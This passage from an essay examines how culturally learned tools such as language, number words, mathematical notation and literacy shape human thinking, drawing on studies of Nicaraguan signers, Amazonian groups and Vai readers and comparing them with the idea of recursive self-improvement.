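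The signers who had learned the early form of the language did worse on false-belief tasks, although they were about ten years older. According to The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind*, only people who used words such as "think" and "know" passed. When Pyers and Senghas tested the signers again in 2003, the older signers who had learned more words for mental states had also become better at understanding false beliefs. If people learned about minds mainly by examining their own thoughts or watching others, the older signers should have been ahead from the start, because they had had more years to do both.

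But 18 people is a small sample, and nobody assigned them at random to a richer or poorer language. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) reports a more extreme case. It covers four deaf Nicaraguan adults, with an average age of 31.5, who had never learned a spoken or signed language and communicated with their families through gestures of their own. The comparison groups were six of the early signers and eight hearing Spanish speakers with hardly any schooling. The four adults did as well as the others at working out what another person could see, but worse at understanding false beliefs.

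The hearing group makes it less likely that schooling explains the whole difference. But some people in both comparison groups also failed the false-belief test, including some who had used Spanish all their lives. The test must therefore be difficult for reasons other than a lack of language, and someone who fails it may still understand that others can be mistaken.

Studies elsewhere give mixed results. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) reports that deaf children of hearing parents who learned a language late were also late to understand false beliefs, even in tests that used as few words as possible. By contrast, *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (2025) reviews a study of deaf young adults in which neither skill in sign language nor the age of learning it predicted scores on harder tests,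 such as understanding a double bluff. The reviewers criticise that study because it probably tested people in writing and because it included participants who had got the control questions wrong. On balance, language probably helps people understand false beliefs. It is less clear that language creates the ability, because people might inherit a capacity that develops fully only with conversation.

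### Nativist objections

Nativists, who think genes supply specialised abilities such as mindreading and grammar, can point to experiments in which infants and apes move their eyes as though they expect a person to act on a mistaken belief. The infants couldn't yet talk, so nobody could have taught them about beliefs in conversation. Heyes replies that the eye movements may come from a different mechanism, or simply from attention to colours, shapes and movement. In support, she cites experiments in which a second demanding task disrupted adults' deliberate reasoning about minds but not the automatic kind. Other researchers have also had difficulty repeating the infant results.

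Another objection is that people need mindreading to communicate at all, since a listener has to work out what a speaker means. If so, children couldn't learn mindreading through language. Heyes answers that a child needs only a basic grasp of what others are trying to do and what they have seen. Evidence from the isolated Nicaraguan adults is consistent with this answer, because they had no language but understood what other people could see.

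Language is the hardest case for Heyes, and she writes about it as a self-described outsider. She expected to find that language was an instinct but changed her mind. Children with "specific language impairment" also have trouble with other kinds of learning. Computer models can learn complicated grammatical constructions without built-in rules for language. Adults frequently correct children's grammar, which weakens Noam Chomsky's argument that children hear too little evidence to learn it. Defenders of innate grammar reply that this evidence concerns how people use language, not the inherited knowledge underneath. Heyes doubts that further evidence will settle the dispute.

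The Nicaraguan case also partly supports nativists. The first signers had no existing language to copy, and even the gestures of isolated deaf people can have regular grammatical patterns, which suggests a strong inherited readiness for language. Yet the early language had few words for thoughts, and later children extended it, so inheritance and cultural accumulation may both be essential. Culture can improve how people learn as long as they can pass on better or worse versions of these abilities without genetic change.

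### A loop made of culture

In *The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (2020), Heyes and the philosopher Jonathan Birch propose that such improvements could build on one another through culture-culture coevolution. A culturally inherited mental mechanism changes in response to people's cultural surroundings. The new version alters those surroundings, which makes a further change in the mechanism possible. Unlike gene-culture coevolution, this process requires no genetic change.

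Birch and Heyes think the process began slowly, with parents who had useful skills raising more surviving children, who learned the skills from them. Something similar may be happening among dolphins in Shark Bay, Australia. Some mothers there wear sponges on their beaks to search the sea floor for food, and their daughters learn to do the same. Mothers that use sponges have more offspring than others.

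Next, human children began to learn from their parents whom to watch. Birch and Heyes suggest that by about 700,000 years ago, our ancestors could also follow explicit rules, such as "learn to shape flint from whoever makes the most symmetrical tools". Learners could now find the best expert in a large group and copy that person closely. Small improvements spread because skilled people attracted more learners, so their spread no longer depended on successful parents having more children.

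The same competition could then improve the abilities people learn with. Adults help children learn to imitate partly by imitating them, so adults who imitate better should help children become better imitators. Birch and Heyes describe this as a positive feedback loop. They also expect groups that imitate well to cooperate better and know more about their surroundings. Such groups would attract migrants and grow, and so have more people who might invent something.

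This is a hypothesis about events nobody recorded. It seems likely that better imitators give children more practice. But Birch and Heyes also suppose that migrating parents chose groups by rules such as moving to where people looked healthiest. Health depends on food, disease and luck as well as on imitation, so selection for good imitation may have been weak.

If the loop did operate, it is the closest match in human history to improving the improver. Children who get better at learning from others can use that ability for everything they learn afterwards, including how to learn from others, much like Yudkowsky's AI with its improved memory. A better canoe, by contrast, carries more fish but doesn't help anyone learn to build canoes. Mindreading may also help people improve mindreading itself. Heyes considers it the most likely special ingredient of human teaching, and adults use conversation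 to teach children about minds, so people who understand minds better should be better at teaching others to understand them.

The resemblance is limited because the starter kit still does the underlying learning, and Heyes sees no evidence that associative learning has changed in kind during human evolution. Yudkowsky's protected level therefore still exists, but it contains much less of the mind than he supposed. Each round of the loop also takes roughly as long as a child takes to grow up and influence other children.

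Better copying has a ceiling too. Suppose each generation retains a fraction p of the previous generation's stock of skills, K, and adds a new skills of its own. The stock stops growing when losses equal additions:

(1 − p)K = a, so K = a/(1 − p).

This has the same form as the total for the feedback gain, so a slight improvement in copying that is already good can make a culture far richer. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the stock of skills by ten. But p can't exceed 1, and even with perfect copying the stock only grows steadily, by a skills per generation. For growth to accelerate, each generation would also have to invent more than the last.

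### Whether learned minds can change quickly

Heyes finds no evidence that imitation and mindreading have gradually become more innate, though we might expect natural selection to favour children who need less experience to develop such useful abilities. She suggests that learned abilities can adjust more easily to things that change too fast for genetic evolution, such as who in a group knows what, or which gestures and rituals its members use.

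Hanson reacted enthusiastically when he later read Heyes's book. He had believed that genes fixed most of the human mind hundreds of thousands of years ago, and he now thought human nature was more recent and more pliable. He considers cultural evolution much more powerful than genetic evolution, so he was inclined to guess that culture produced everything it could have, apart from the core abilities that got culture going. He concluded that new gadgets could change human nature deeply and quickly even without technology, and that cultural drift could destroy existing ones. One commenter objected that learned abilities are not necessarily quick to change.

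Brown makes that objection in detail by comparing the human arm, which evolved genetically, with the bow and arrow, which evolved culturally. Both have many parts that must fit together, so a random change to either will probably make it worse. But bows can improve quickly because their makers see how they work. A maker can try a new string, notice what goes wrong, adjust the other parts and try again, many times in one life. Other people can then copy the result.

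Brown argues that cognitive gadgets are more like arms in these respects. People can't see the associations that let them imitate, so they have little idea how to improve them. They know that mirrors help dancers, but they mostly think of dancing together as fun or as a way to bond, and might not notice if a change to the dance made children worse at imitating. A gadget also probably has many interdependent parts. People build their gadgets largely in childhood, and an adult can't replace a well-established way of imitating the way an experienced bow-maker can make a new bow after hearing of a better design.

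Brown doesn't claim to have refuted the theory that these abilities are learned, and Heyes already expected them to improve mostly by accident rather than by deliberate design. But accidental improvements to a complicated mechanism are rare, so Brown's argument weakens Heyes's explanation of why genes haven't taken over from learning. Brown suggests that Heyes could respond by denying that these abilities are complex or tightly integrated, though she thinks this would be a major concession.

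The Nicaraguan signers are a partial counterexample, because some adults improved at understanding false beliefs within two years. But they were catching up with younger people who already had the skill, and they may have acquired new concepts without rebuilding the mechanism that uses them. Their progress is evidence of how quickly an existing improvement can spread, but not of how quickly people can make a new one. Reading has spread even further, to more than 80 per cent of humanity in about 6,000 years, but it depends on written marks that people can inspect and redesign. Nobody could inspect and redesign imitation in this way, which may be why a loop so similar to self-improvement could run for hundreds of thousands of years without accelerating out of control.

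## Number words, numerals and mathematical notation

People can look at a numeral, find it awkward and change it, whereas they can't inspect how they imitate. This makes numerals and mathematical symbols promising candidates for a cognitive tool that helps people invent others. To find out what number words, the simplest of these tools, add to human thinking, psychologists have studied people whose languages have few or none.

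### Quantities without count words

Without counting, people can recognise exact quantities up to about three and estimate larger ones. Infants and many animals can do both. The estimates get less precise as the quantities grow, so telling 10 dots from 12 is about as hard as telling 50 from 60.

For *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004), Peter Gordon tested seven adults from the Pirahã, a group of fewer than 200 hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon. In most tasks he laid out some objects and asked the participant to lay out the same number of batteries. In another, he put nuts into a can, took them out one at a time and asked whether any were left. The participants did well with two or three objects and much worse with more, but their answers were still close to the right number on average. The spread of their answers was about 15 per cent of the quantity, which is typical of college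 students who are estimating.

Gordon's participants made mistakes even when they only had to match one row of batteries with another. He took this as rare evidence for strong linguistic determinism, the view that people can't have certain thoughts if their language has no way to express them.

In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) repeated the matching tasks with 14 Pirahã adults. In each task, the participants had to put out as many balloons as there were spools of thread on a table.

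| How the participant saw the spools | Trials correct |
|---|---|
| In an even row, with balloons placed alongside | 54 of 56 |
| In a row with irregular gaps | 50 of 56 |
| In a row at right angles to the balloons | 24 of 56 |
| In a row that the experimenter then hid | 24 of 56 |
| Dropped one by one into an opaque cup | 12 of 36 |

Frank and his colleagues also found that the Pirahã have no word for "one". When the researchers added spools one at a time, everyone called a single spool *hói*, which Gordon had translated as "roughly one". When they started with ten spools and took them away, some people used *hói* for as many as six, so the word probably means something like "few".

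People who have no word for "one" could therefore match large sets exactly, as long as they didn't have to remember the number or reproduce it somewhere else. Frank and his colleagues suspect that Gordon's batteries had rolled about on an uneven surface. But Caleb Everett and Keren Madora later found errors in the same simple task in another Pirahã village. They suggested that Frank's participants had benefited from earlier attempts to introduce number words in their village, so the near-perfect scores are weaker evidence of what people can do without number words.

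### A missing concept or a missing tool

A language can have number words without its speakers using them to count. In *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004) tested 55 speakers of Mundurukú, which has words for one to five. The speakers used the word for five, which can also mean "a handful", for anything from five to nine dots, and they used it only 28 per cent of the time when they saw exactly five.

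The Mundurukú were nearly as good as French speakers at choosing the larger of two sets of 20 to 80 dots, and just as good at judging whether two sets added together would outnumber a third. But they had trouble with exact subtraction, even when the answer was only 0, 1 or 2. They were almost always right when they started with fewer than four dots. When they started with eight, they picked the correct answer from three options about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. Pica and his colleagues think the Mundurukú lack a counting routine, in which people pair each object with the next word in a fixed list.

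Comparisons between the Mundurukú and the French can't isolate the effect of counting, because the two groups differ in many other ways. *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range* (Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi, 2022) avoided part of this problem by comparing 30 adults within one group, the Tsimane' of Bolivia. Half could count to somewhere between six and 20, and the others to at least 40. They were shown a row of objects and had to make a line with the same number of objects at right angles to it. According to MIT News' *Study suggests words are needed to think about numbers*, someone who could count to ten began to make mistakes at eight or nine, while someone who could count to 15 began at 13 or 14.

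Pitt and his colleagues conclude that count words make exact concepts of larger numbers possible. People who count higher may also have had more schooling or more practice with quantities, either of which could improve their matching. But general practice wouldn't obviously make each person's matching become inaccurate so close to the highest number they can count to.

People can fail these tasks and still have the idea of an exact number. English speakers have it, yet they match like the Pirahã when experimenters keep them from counting (Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson 2008, *Language as a Cognitive Technology*). Success at the simplest task doesn't show a concept of "exactly seven" either, because a participant can put one balloon next to each spool without representing the total. The Pirahã results suggest that people without count words understand that one object more or less spoils a match,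 but have no way to hold on to a particular large number. They mainly lack a memory aid, but this also limits which numbers they can think about, because an exact number is of little use in reasoning if they can't keep it in mind.

The aid doesn't have to be words, and Gibson accepts that fingers could serve instead. Brian Butterworth and his colleagues gave exact number tasks to Australian children who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, which have no words for high exact numbers. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition in an indigenous Amazonian group* reports that these children did as well as English-speaking children from Melbourne, using spatial strategies where the Melbourne children used language. But having fingers is not enough. Some Mundurukú could count slowly on their fingers and toes but rarely did, and some deaf Nicaraguans don't use their fingers to keep track of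 numbers at all.

Speakers of Awetý, another Brazilian language, have made this kind of counting systematic. Their expression for ten means "our hands are complete", and the one for 20 means "our feet are complete". Da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language with exactly twenty number words*, tested 12 speakers on quantities up to 20. The speakers matched rows of blocks correctly about 97 per cent of the time, and their scores did not differ reliably from those of 12 Portuguese speakers. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The Awetý system makes exact arithmetic possible, but all the speakers said they couldn't count in their language beyond 20, the total number of fingers and toes.

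### What place value puts on paper

Place-value notation has no such limit. In 432, the 4 stands for four hundreds because of its position, and the ten digits 0 to 9 are enough to write any whole number. *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems* (Zhang and Norman, 1995) explains the advantage by separating what a reader can see on the page from what they must remember.

Zhang and Norman analyse numeral systems at four levels: the number of dimensions, how each dimension is represented, the base and the symbols. A tally has one dimension, the number of strokes. Hindu-Arabic numerals have two, the value of each digit (0 to 9) and its power of ten. Readers have to memorise which value each digit's shape stands for, but they can see the power from its position. The ancient Greeks used unrelated letters for 2, 20 and 200 (β, κ and σ), so their readers had to memorise both the value and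 the power. In a conference paper two years earlier, *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, Zhang and Norman described numerals as representations spread across the mind and the environment.

Positional notation makes some judgements almost automatic. People can tell that 1,000 is larger than 999 because it has more digits, whereas the Roman numeral VIII is longer than X but smaller. Positional notation also reduces what people have to remember during a calculation. In long multiplication, they need to think about only two digits and a carried number at a time, and can keep the rest on paper. According to the extended mind thesis, the paper could count as part of the person's mind.

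### Multiplying XXVII by XVI

To see what this saves, suppose someone multiplies 27 by 16 using Hindu-Arabic numerals. They start with 27 times 6. Six sevens are 42, so they write 2 and carry 4. Six twos are 12, and adding the 4 gives 16, which makes the first line 162. Multiplying by the 1 in 16 takes two more products and gives 27, which they write one place to the left as 270. They then add 162 and 270 to get 432. Ignoring copying, the calculation takes eight steps, made up of four products and four additions of small numbers.

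To do the same in Roman numerals, someone can multiply every symbol in one number by every symbol in the other:

| × | X | X | V | I | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | C | C | L | X | X |
| **V** | L | L | XXV | V | V |
| **I** | X | X | V | I | I |

This takes 15 products. Collecting the symbols gives two Cs, three Ls, six Xs, four Vs and two Is. The four Vs become two Xs, which makes eight Xs. Five of those become an L, making four Ls, which become two Cs. The answer is CCCCXXXII, or 432. The 15 products and five exchanges add up to 20 steps, not counting sorting the symbols. The difference between the two systems grows with longer numerals. Multiplying 888 by itself takes nine products with Hindu-Arabic digits, but 144 with Roman numerals (DCCCLXXXVIII).

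The Roman steps are easier, though. Leaving out multiplication by one, Hindu-Arabic users have to memorise 36 single-digit products, while Roman users need only 21 for the symbols from V to M. Adding Roman numerals mostly involves combining symbols and exchanging them. A practised person could also treat XX or II as a single group, which would reduce the number of products from 15 to nine. Dirk Schlimm and Hansjörg Neth modelled both systems step by step in *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices* (2008) and found them computationally similar, with different trade-offs between the notation, the method and the aids people use.

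The anthropologist Stephen Chrisomalis makes the more basic objection that Romans calculated with an abacus or with counters on a board, and used their numerals to record the result, not to work it out. Comparing the two notations for arithmetic on paper therefore tests Roman numerals on a task the Romans didn't use them for. The Roman symbols fit a counting board well, because someone can put down one counter for each symbol and then exchange five Is for a V, two Vs for an X, and so on.

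Chrisomalis's objection means we can't infer from the count of steps that Romans were slow at sums. Someone skilled with a counting board could be very fast. But moving a counter erases the previous stage of the calculation, while working on paper leaves every stage visible to check, teach or study. This difference probably mattered more to mathematicians than to shopkeepers.

### An abacus in the head

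Some people learn to calculate by moving the beads of an imagined abacus, and they can become extraordinarily fast. In a randomised trial published in 2016, David Barner and his colleagues tested whether this training also improves thinking more generally. Over three years, 204 schoolchildren in India, aged five to seven at the start, learned either the mental abacus or additional conventional mathematics.

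The abacus group became better at arithmetic than the other children, but the training didn't improve general abilities such as working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a short time. Children who already had good spatial working memory learned the technique best. Some other researchers report wider benefits, such as better reasoning or visual attention. A randomised trial is better evidence than a comparison with children who already attend abacus classes, since those children may have differed from others before they started.

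The result fits Yudkowsky's idea of a protected level fairly well. The children gained a new procedure for arithmetic and internalized enough of the abacus to work without a physical one. But an underlying capacity that the abacus had not changed still limited how well they could use the procedure.

### The slow spread of Hindu-Arabic numerals

Indian mathematicians were using decimal place value by about the seventh century, and al-Khwarizmi explained it in Baghdad in the ninth. A Spanish manuscript of 976 contains the digits 1 to 9 but no zero. In 1202, Leonardo of Pisa (Fibonacci) published a book showing merchants how to use the full system. But in 1299 the guild of money changers in Florence forbade its members to use the new numerals in their account books. Historians often attribute the ban to how easily a 0 could be changed into a 6 or a 9.

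According to *Learning and understanding numeral systems*, Europeans replaced Roman numerals between 1200 and 1500, for reasons that are still largely unclear. The change was still incomplete in the 16th century, when the German arithmetic teacher Adam Ries taught calculation with counters as well as with a pen. Some English accountants kept using Roman numerals into the 17th century.

People were slow to adopt Hindu-Arabic numerals, which suggests that the numerals did not make everyone's calculations dramatically easier. Chrisomalis's point explains much of the delay, because merchants who already had a good counting board gained less from the new digits. Written calculation also used up paper and required people to memorise more. Numerals are more useful when others can read them, so early adopters received only part of the benefit. Italian merchants' sons learned the new methods at special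 schools, which suggests that the change depended partly on younger people replacing older ones who never switched.

### Did notation speed up mathematics?

Place value alone didn't produce modern mathematics quickly. Indian mathematicians had it for about a thousand years before Newton and Leibniz developed calculus. Al-Khwarizmi, who helped spread the numerals, wrote his algebra entirely in words. In one of his problems, a square and ten roots equal thirty-nine, which we would write as x² + 10x = 39. He divided such equations into six types and gave a separate rule for each.

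In 1591 the French mathematician François Viète began to use letters for known quantities as well as unknown ones. A mathematician could now write down a whole class of equations and work on all of them at once. After mathematicians also accepted negative numbers, a single formula covered every equation of the form ax² + bx + c = 0:

x = (−b ± √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a.

Better notation can also suggest new questions. In 1637 René Descartes wrote powers much as we do now, with a³ for a × a × a. Multiplying powers then means adding the small numbers, so a² × a³ = a⁵, and in general

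aᵐ × aⁿ = aᵐ⁺ⁿ.

It is natural to wonder what happens if m and n are both ½. The rule gives a^½ × a^½ = a¹, so a^½ must be the square root of a. The words "square" and "cube" don't prompt anyone to ask this. In the 1660s Newton extended a known rule for expanding whole-number powers to fractional ones, and obtained infinite series such as

√(1 − x²) = 1 − x²/2 − x⁴/8 − ...

He used series like this to find areas under curves while developing calculus. The notation helped him create a more powerful method for solving problems, which is what improving the improver requires.

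But exceptional mathematicians also reached similar results without these symbols. Nicole Oresme worked with fractional powers in the 14th century, and Girolamo Cardano published the solution of cubic equations in 1545, mostly in words. By the early 16th century, mathematicians in Kerala in southern India had found infinite series for sines and for π, which they recorded in verse. Symbols probably helped more people to understand such discoveries and apply them to problems their discoverers hadn't considered.

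The dates are consistent with a large acceleration in mathematics. About 700 years passed between al-Khwarizmi's algebra and Cardano's work on cubic equations, but less than 90 between Viète's use of letters for quantities and the invention of calculus. But Europe also acquired printing, more universities and many more mathematicians around this time, so we can't attribute the whole difference to notation.

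Calculus itself offers a somewhat better comparison, because Newton and Leibniz wrote similar ideas in different ways. Newton put a dot over a changing quantity to show its rate of change. Leibniz wrote dy/dx, which makes some rules easy to remember. For example, if y depends on u and u depends on x, then

dy/dx = dy/du × du/dx,

as though the two du's cancelled. Most British mathematicians kept Newton's dots through the 18th century, while mathematicians on the Continent built on Leibniz's work and moved ahead. In 1812 a group of Cambridge students, including Charles Babbage, founded a society to promote the Continental methods.

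Notation can't explain all of the British lag. A bitter dispute over who had invented calculus had also isolated British mathematicians, and the historian Niccolò Guicciardini has argued that they did more good work in this period than the traditional story suggests. Even if the dots caused the entire lag, they set Britain back by decades rather than centuries. But both notations were usable, so doing without symbolic algebra altogether could have caused a far longer delay. My best guess is generations, but the length can't be estimated reliably from the historical record.

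Notation also has limits that kept these gains from compounding for long. Large improvements are rare, and once people had place value, no later change to whole-number numerals helped nearly as much. Each mathematician still has to spend years learning the symbols before adding to them. Because a notation works only if other people can read it, a community may keep a worse one long after someone has invented a better one, as the merchants did with Roman numerals and the British with Newton's dots.

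## Writing and reading

Writing can preserve almost anything people say, not just quantities as numerals do. The oldest known writing, from Mesopotamia, dates from about 3200 BC, and most of it records goods such as grain and sheep. Writing changes thinking in two ways. It stores information outside people's heads, where the information can outlast its author, and learning to read changes people's brains. Scholars who lost their library would lose the stored information but keep the brain changes that came from learning to read.

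### Records that outlast their authors

The anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary scholar Ian Watt argued that oral traditions continually lose whatever no longer matters to the people who tell them. Goody found an example in Gonja, a state in northern Ghana. Around 1900, British officials wrote down a local story that the state's founder had seven sons, each of whom ruled one of its seven divisions. Sixty years later, two of the divisions had disappeared, and people said the founder had five sons. *Rethinking the Goody Myth* (Cole and Cole, 2006) describes this process as automatic updating, which leaves people with little idea of how the past differed from the present.

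Written records can help people detect changes that are too slow for one person to measure reliably. In the second century BC, the Greek astronomer Hipparchus compared his own measurement of the star Spica with one that Timocharis had made about 160 years earlier. Spica had moved by about two degrees relative to the equinox, the point where the sun crosses the celestial equator. Hipparchus concluded that all the stars slowly shift in this way. The true rate is about one degree every 72 years, so someone who watched the sky for 40 years would have seen a shift of little more than half a degree. That would have been hard to distinguish from a measurement error with ancient instruments.

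People can preserve information accurately without writing, as Indian priests have done by passing on the Vedic hymns by memory for about 3,000 years. But memorising takes years of work, so people do it only for things they already consider important. Nobody in Timocharis's time had reason to think the position of Spica would matter to later generations. With writing, people could easily keep information before anyone knew what it was good for.

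In one of Plato's dialogues, discussed in *Literacy without Schooling* (Scribner and Cole, 1978), Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful because they will rely on external aids. He was probably right that readers would memorise less. This is a loss when they are separated from their books, but it also leaves them time to learn other things.

### How the brain learns to read

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene argues that humans can't have evolved a brain mechanism for reading, because writing is too recent and, until the last century, too few people used it. He and Laurent Cohen therefore proposed neuronal recycling, the idea that people learn to read by adapting brain systems that evolved for other purposes. Readers in every culture rely on the visual word form area, a small region on the underside of the left hemisphere. In people who can't read, this region responds to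 faces, objects and other shapes.

Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned the brains of 63 adults in Portugal and Brazil. Ten were illiterate, 22 had never gone to school but had learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned at school as children. Most earlier studies had compared people who had gone to school with people who hadn't, so they couldn't separate the effects of reading from those of schooling. This study could, because it included people who could read but had never gone to school.

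During the scans, the participants looked at letters, faces, houses, tools and checkerboards, and listened to speech. All the groups followed spoken instructions equally well, so the differences between their brains were probably not due to inattention. Several responses were stronger in better readers:

- **Letters.** The visual word form area responded more strongly to strings of letters. Reading performance accounted for nearly half of the variation between people.
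- **Other images.** Visual areas at the back of the brain also responded more strongly. In the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, this was true of horizontal checkerboards but not vertical ones, presumably because Portuguese text runs horizontally.
- **Language.** Written sentences activated almost the entire left-hemisphere network for spoken language. The response to spoken sentences also roughly doubled in a region that processes the sounds of speech.

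The losses were much smaller. The visual word form area responded less to faces and checkerboards in readers. But the decline appeared only some distance from the centre of each person's face-responsive patch. Dehaene and his colleagues didn't test how well the participants recognised faces, so we can't conclude that readers are worse at it.

Nearly all the gains also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults. The weaker response to faces appeared mainly in those who had learned as children, when the visual cortex is easier to reshape. The late learners used more of both hemispheres when they read, including regions involved in slow, effortful reading.

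### Whether reading displaces other abilities

The readers in these scans may have differed from the non-readers before they learned to read. Skeide, Kumar and colleagues therefore scanned Hindi speakers from two villages in northern India before and after a six-month period in which 21 of them took a reading course and nine had no lessons (*Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, 2017). The average student went from knowing about 10 letters to about 34, and from reading fewer than one of the test words to seven.

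Skeide and his colleagues scanned the villagers while they rested. After the course, activity in the students' visual cortex had become more closely synchronised with activity in two structures deep in the brain, one that helps control eye movements and another that helps direct visual attention. The students whose brains changed most tended to learn the most letters.

Skeide and colleagues call this reorganisation "massive", a strong word for such a small study. They began with 51 people but could analyse only 30, and lost more than half of the untrained group. They also acknowledge that practice with any complicated symbols might have had the same effect, since the untrained group did nothing comparable.

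A larger study in the same part of India, *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction* (Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), examined whether reading displaces other abilities and found that it doesn't. The participants were more than 90 adults, ranging from people who couldn't read to skilled readers. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain* (2019), literacy didn't shrink or move the areas that respond to faces, houses or tools. Letters and faces produced more similar patterns of activity in readers than in non-readers, which suggests that the brain can use the same area for several purposes.

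The evidence from children is mixed on whether visual areas respond less to other things as they come to respond to words. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year of school. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* (2024) reviews long-term studies of children in which areas that had responded to pictures of tools or limbs came to respond to words. But *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* (2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned five-year-olds to lessons in reading or spoken language. The reading lessons changed the children's visual responses, but stronger responses to words weren't accompanied by weaker responses to faces or objects. The trial was short, so it can't rule out a trade-off that takes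 years to develop.

The best evidence that learning to read impairs another ability concerns mirror images. People initially tend to treat an image and its mirror image as the same, which makes sense because a dog is the same dog whichever way it faces. But anyone learning the Latin alphabet has to tell b from d. In experiments by Felipe Pegado and his colleagues, literate adults took longer to recognise that two pictures showed the same object if one was a mirror image of the other, but illiterate adults did not. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* (2015) suggests that literacy may affect only those visual habits that interfere with reading.

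Neuroscientists still disagree about how visual circuits adapt to reading. *The reading brain* (Ghuman, Fiez and Boring, 2026) places the visual word form area at the point where the pathways connecting written words with language branch off from earlier visual processing. If so, its location may explain why people in different cultures all use it for reading.

### Hearing the sounds in words

Literacy also changes what people can do with spoken words. In 1979, José Morais and his colleagues asked Portuguese adults to add a sound to the beginning of a word or remove one, as in turning "fland" into "land". Half the participants were illiterate, and the others came from similar backgrounds but had learned to read as adults. When the answer was an invented word, the illiterate participants were right about a fifth of the time and the readers nearly three-quarters of the time. The illiterate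 adults could hold a conversation, so they could hear the difference between similar words, but they had trouble treating a single sound as a separate thing they could add or remove.

This ability to analyse speech seems to come from learning an alphabet rather than from literacy in general. In the 1980s, Charles Read and his colleagues gave similar tasks to adults in China. Those who could read only Chinese characters did about as badly as the illiterate Portuguese, while those who had also learned an alphabetic spelling of Chinese did well.

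In a 1998 study, Alexandre Castro-Caldas and his colleagues scanned the brains of literate and illiterate women in southern Portugal while the women repeated words. Local families had often kept the eldest daughter at home to look after the younger children, who went to school. The illiterate women repeated real words almost as well as the literate women, but they made many more mistakes with invented words, and their brains responded differently to those words.

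Every new word is at first a meaningless string of sounds, so people who are better at repeating such strings may also find it easier to learn vocabulary. Literacy would then slightly improve the ability to learn. But the literate women had also gone to school, and the groups were small, so we can't be sure that reading was responsible.

### Whether literacy created logical thought

Some scholars have made much larger claims for literacy. In 1963 Goody and Watt suggested that the alphabet had helped the ancient Greeks to develop logic and to separate history from myth. A reader can put two texts side by side and notice a conflict that a listener might never catch in two speeches heard a year apart. The classicist Eric Havelock linked the alphabet to the Greek theory of atoms, since both break something familiar into abstract units. Walter Ong, a literary scholar, argued that writing and print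 had transformed human consciousness and given people a stronger sense of themselves as individuals.

Goody was more cautious than many of his critics suggest. Cole and Cole point out that he and Watt also credited Greece's economic revival and its decentralised society. Goody later welcomed evidence from the anthropologist Kathleen Gough that literacy had spread widely in China and India without always making people more democratic or more sceptical of authority. He agreed with her that causes such as literacy are necessary but not sufficient.

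Even the claim that writing was necessary is doubtful. The Indian scholar Pāṇini described Sanskrit in a system of nearly 4,000 terse, highly abstract rules, probably in the fifth or fourth century BC. Historians disagree about whether he used writing, but his students could certainly memorize the rules.

Psychologists who tested the idea on living people struggled instead to isolate the effects of literacy. Patricia Greenfield asked Wolof children in Senegal to sort pictures or objects into groups. Schoolchildren were more willing than unschooled children to sort by colour on one attempt and by shape or function on another, and they could explain their choices more easily. Greenfield thought written language had taught them to think abstractly. But children do many things at school besides reading, including answering questions from adults who already know the answers. Smith (1978) notes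 in *An Ethnography of Literacy in A Vai Town* that in most countries literacy goes with schooling, age and social status.

### Literacy without schools

The Vai of Liberia offered a way around this problem because they have their own script, which people learn outside school. Each of its roughly 200 characters stands for a syllable. Momolu Duwalu Bukele, who is usually credited with inventing it in the 1830s, had carried letters for traders and was astonished that his employer could learn from a letter how he had misbehaved somewhere else. Knowing that writing was possible evidently saved Bukele a great deal of time, since the first writing systems had taken centuries to develop from signs for goods into a full record of speech.

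About 20 per cent of the Vai could read their own script in the 1970s, according to LCHC's *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a history of Michael Cole's laboratory. A friend or relative usually teaches the script in two weeks to two months. About 16 per cent of the Vai had some knowledge of Arabic script, which was used mainly for religion, and only about 6 per cent could read English, which they had learned at school.

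Scribner and Cole first surveyed more than 700 adults and gave them tests on which schooling was known to improve scores. They then tested people's understanding of language. Finally, they watched how the Vai used their script and designed tasks that required similar skills.

| Task | Advantage of Vai readers over non-readers |
|---|---|
| Sorting objects and reasoning from statements | None |
| Explaining what is wrong with an ungrammatical sentence | Small |
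| Understanding a recording broken into words | None |
| Understanding a recording broken into syllables | Clear among advanced readers |
| Explaining a board game to someone who has never seen it | Large |
| Combining the names of pictures to make a new word | Clear |

The pattern fits how the Vai read and write. The script doesn't separate words or mark the tones that distinguish them, so readers say the syllables aloud in different ways until they make sense. This is good practice for understanding speech that arrives one syllable at a time. When the Vai write letters, they usually begin by explaining what the letter is about. Vai readers also began their descriptions of the board game with a general statement, for example that two people race each other.

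In the picture task, participants might see a chicken (*ti-ye*) and a paddle (*laa*) and have to work out the word for "waterside". Non-readers still got about half of these puzzles right. On every task, some non-readers did as well as readers. People who had gone to school did better on many of the general tests, but literacy in the Vai script did not bring the same advantage.

The study is strong evidence that learning to read doesn't by itself make people more logical. But the Vai used their script mostly for letters and for records such as lists of funeral gifts, and rarely for arguments. *Unpackaging literacy* (Scribner and Cole, 1978) reports that 78 per cent of the literate people interviewed had never exchanged letters with a stranger. People who regularly read and criticise arguments might develop skills that these tests would have detected. Scribner and Cole expected wider uses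 of writing to produce more general effects.

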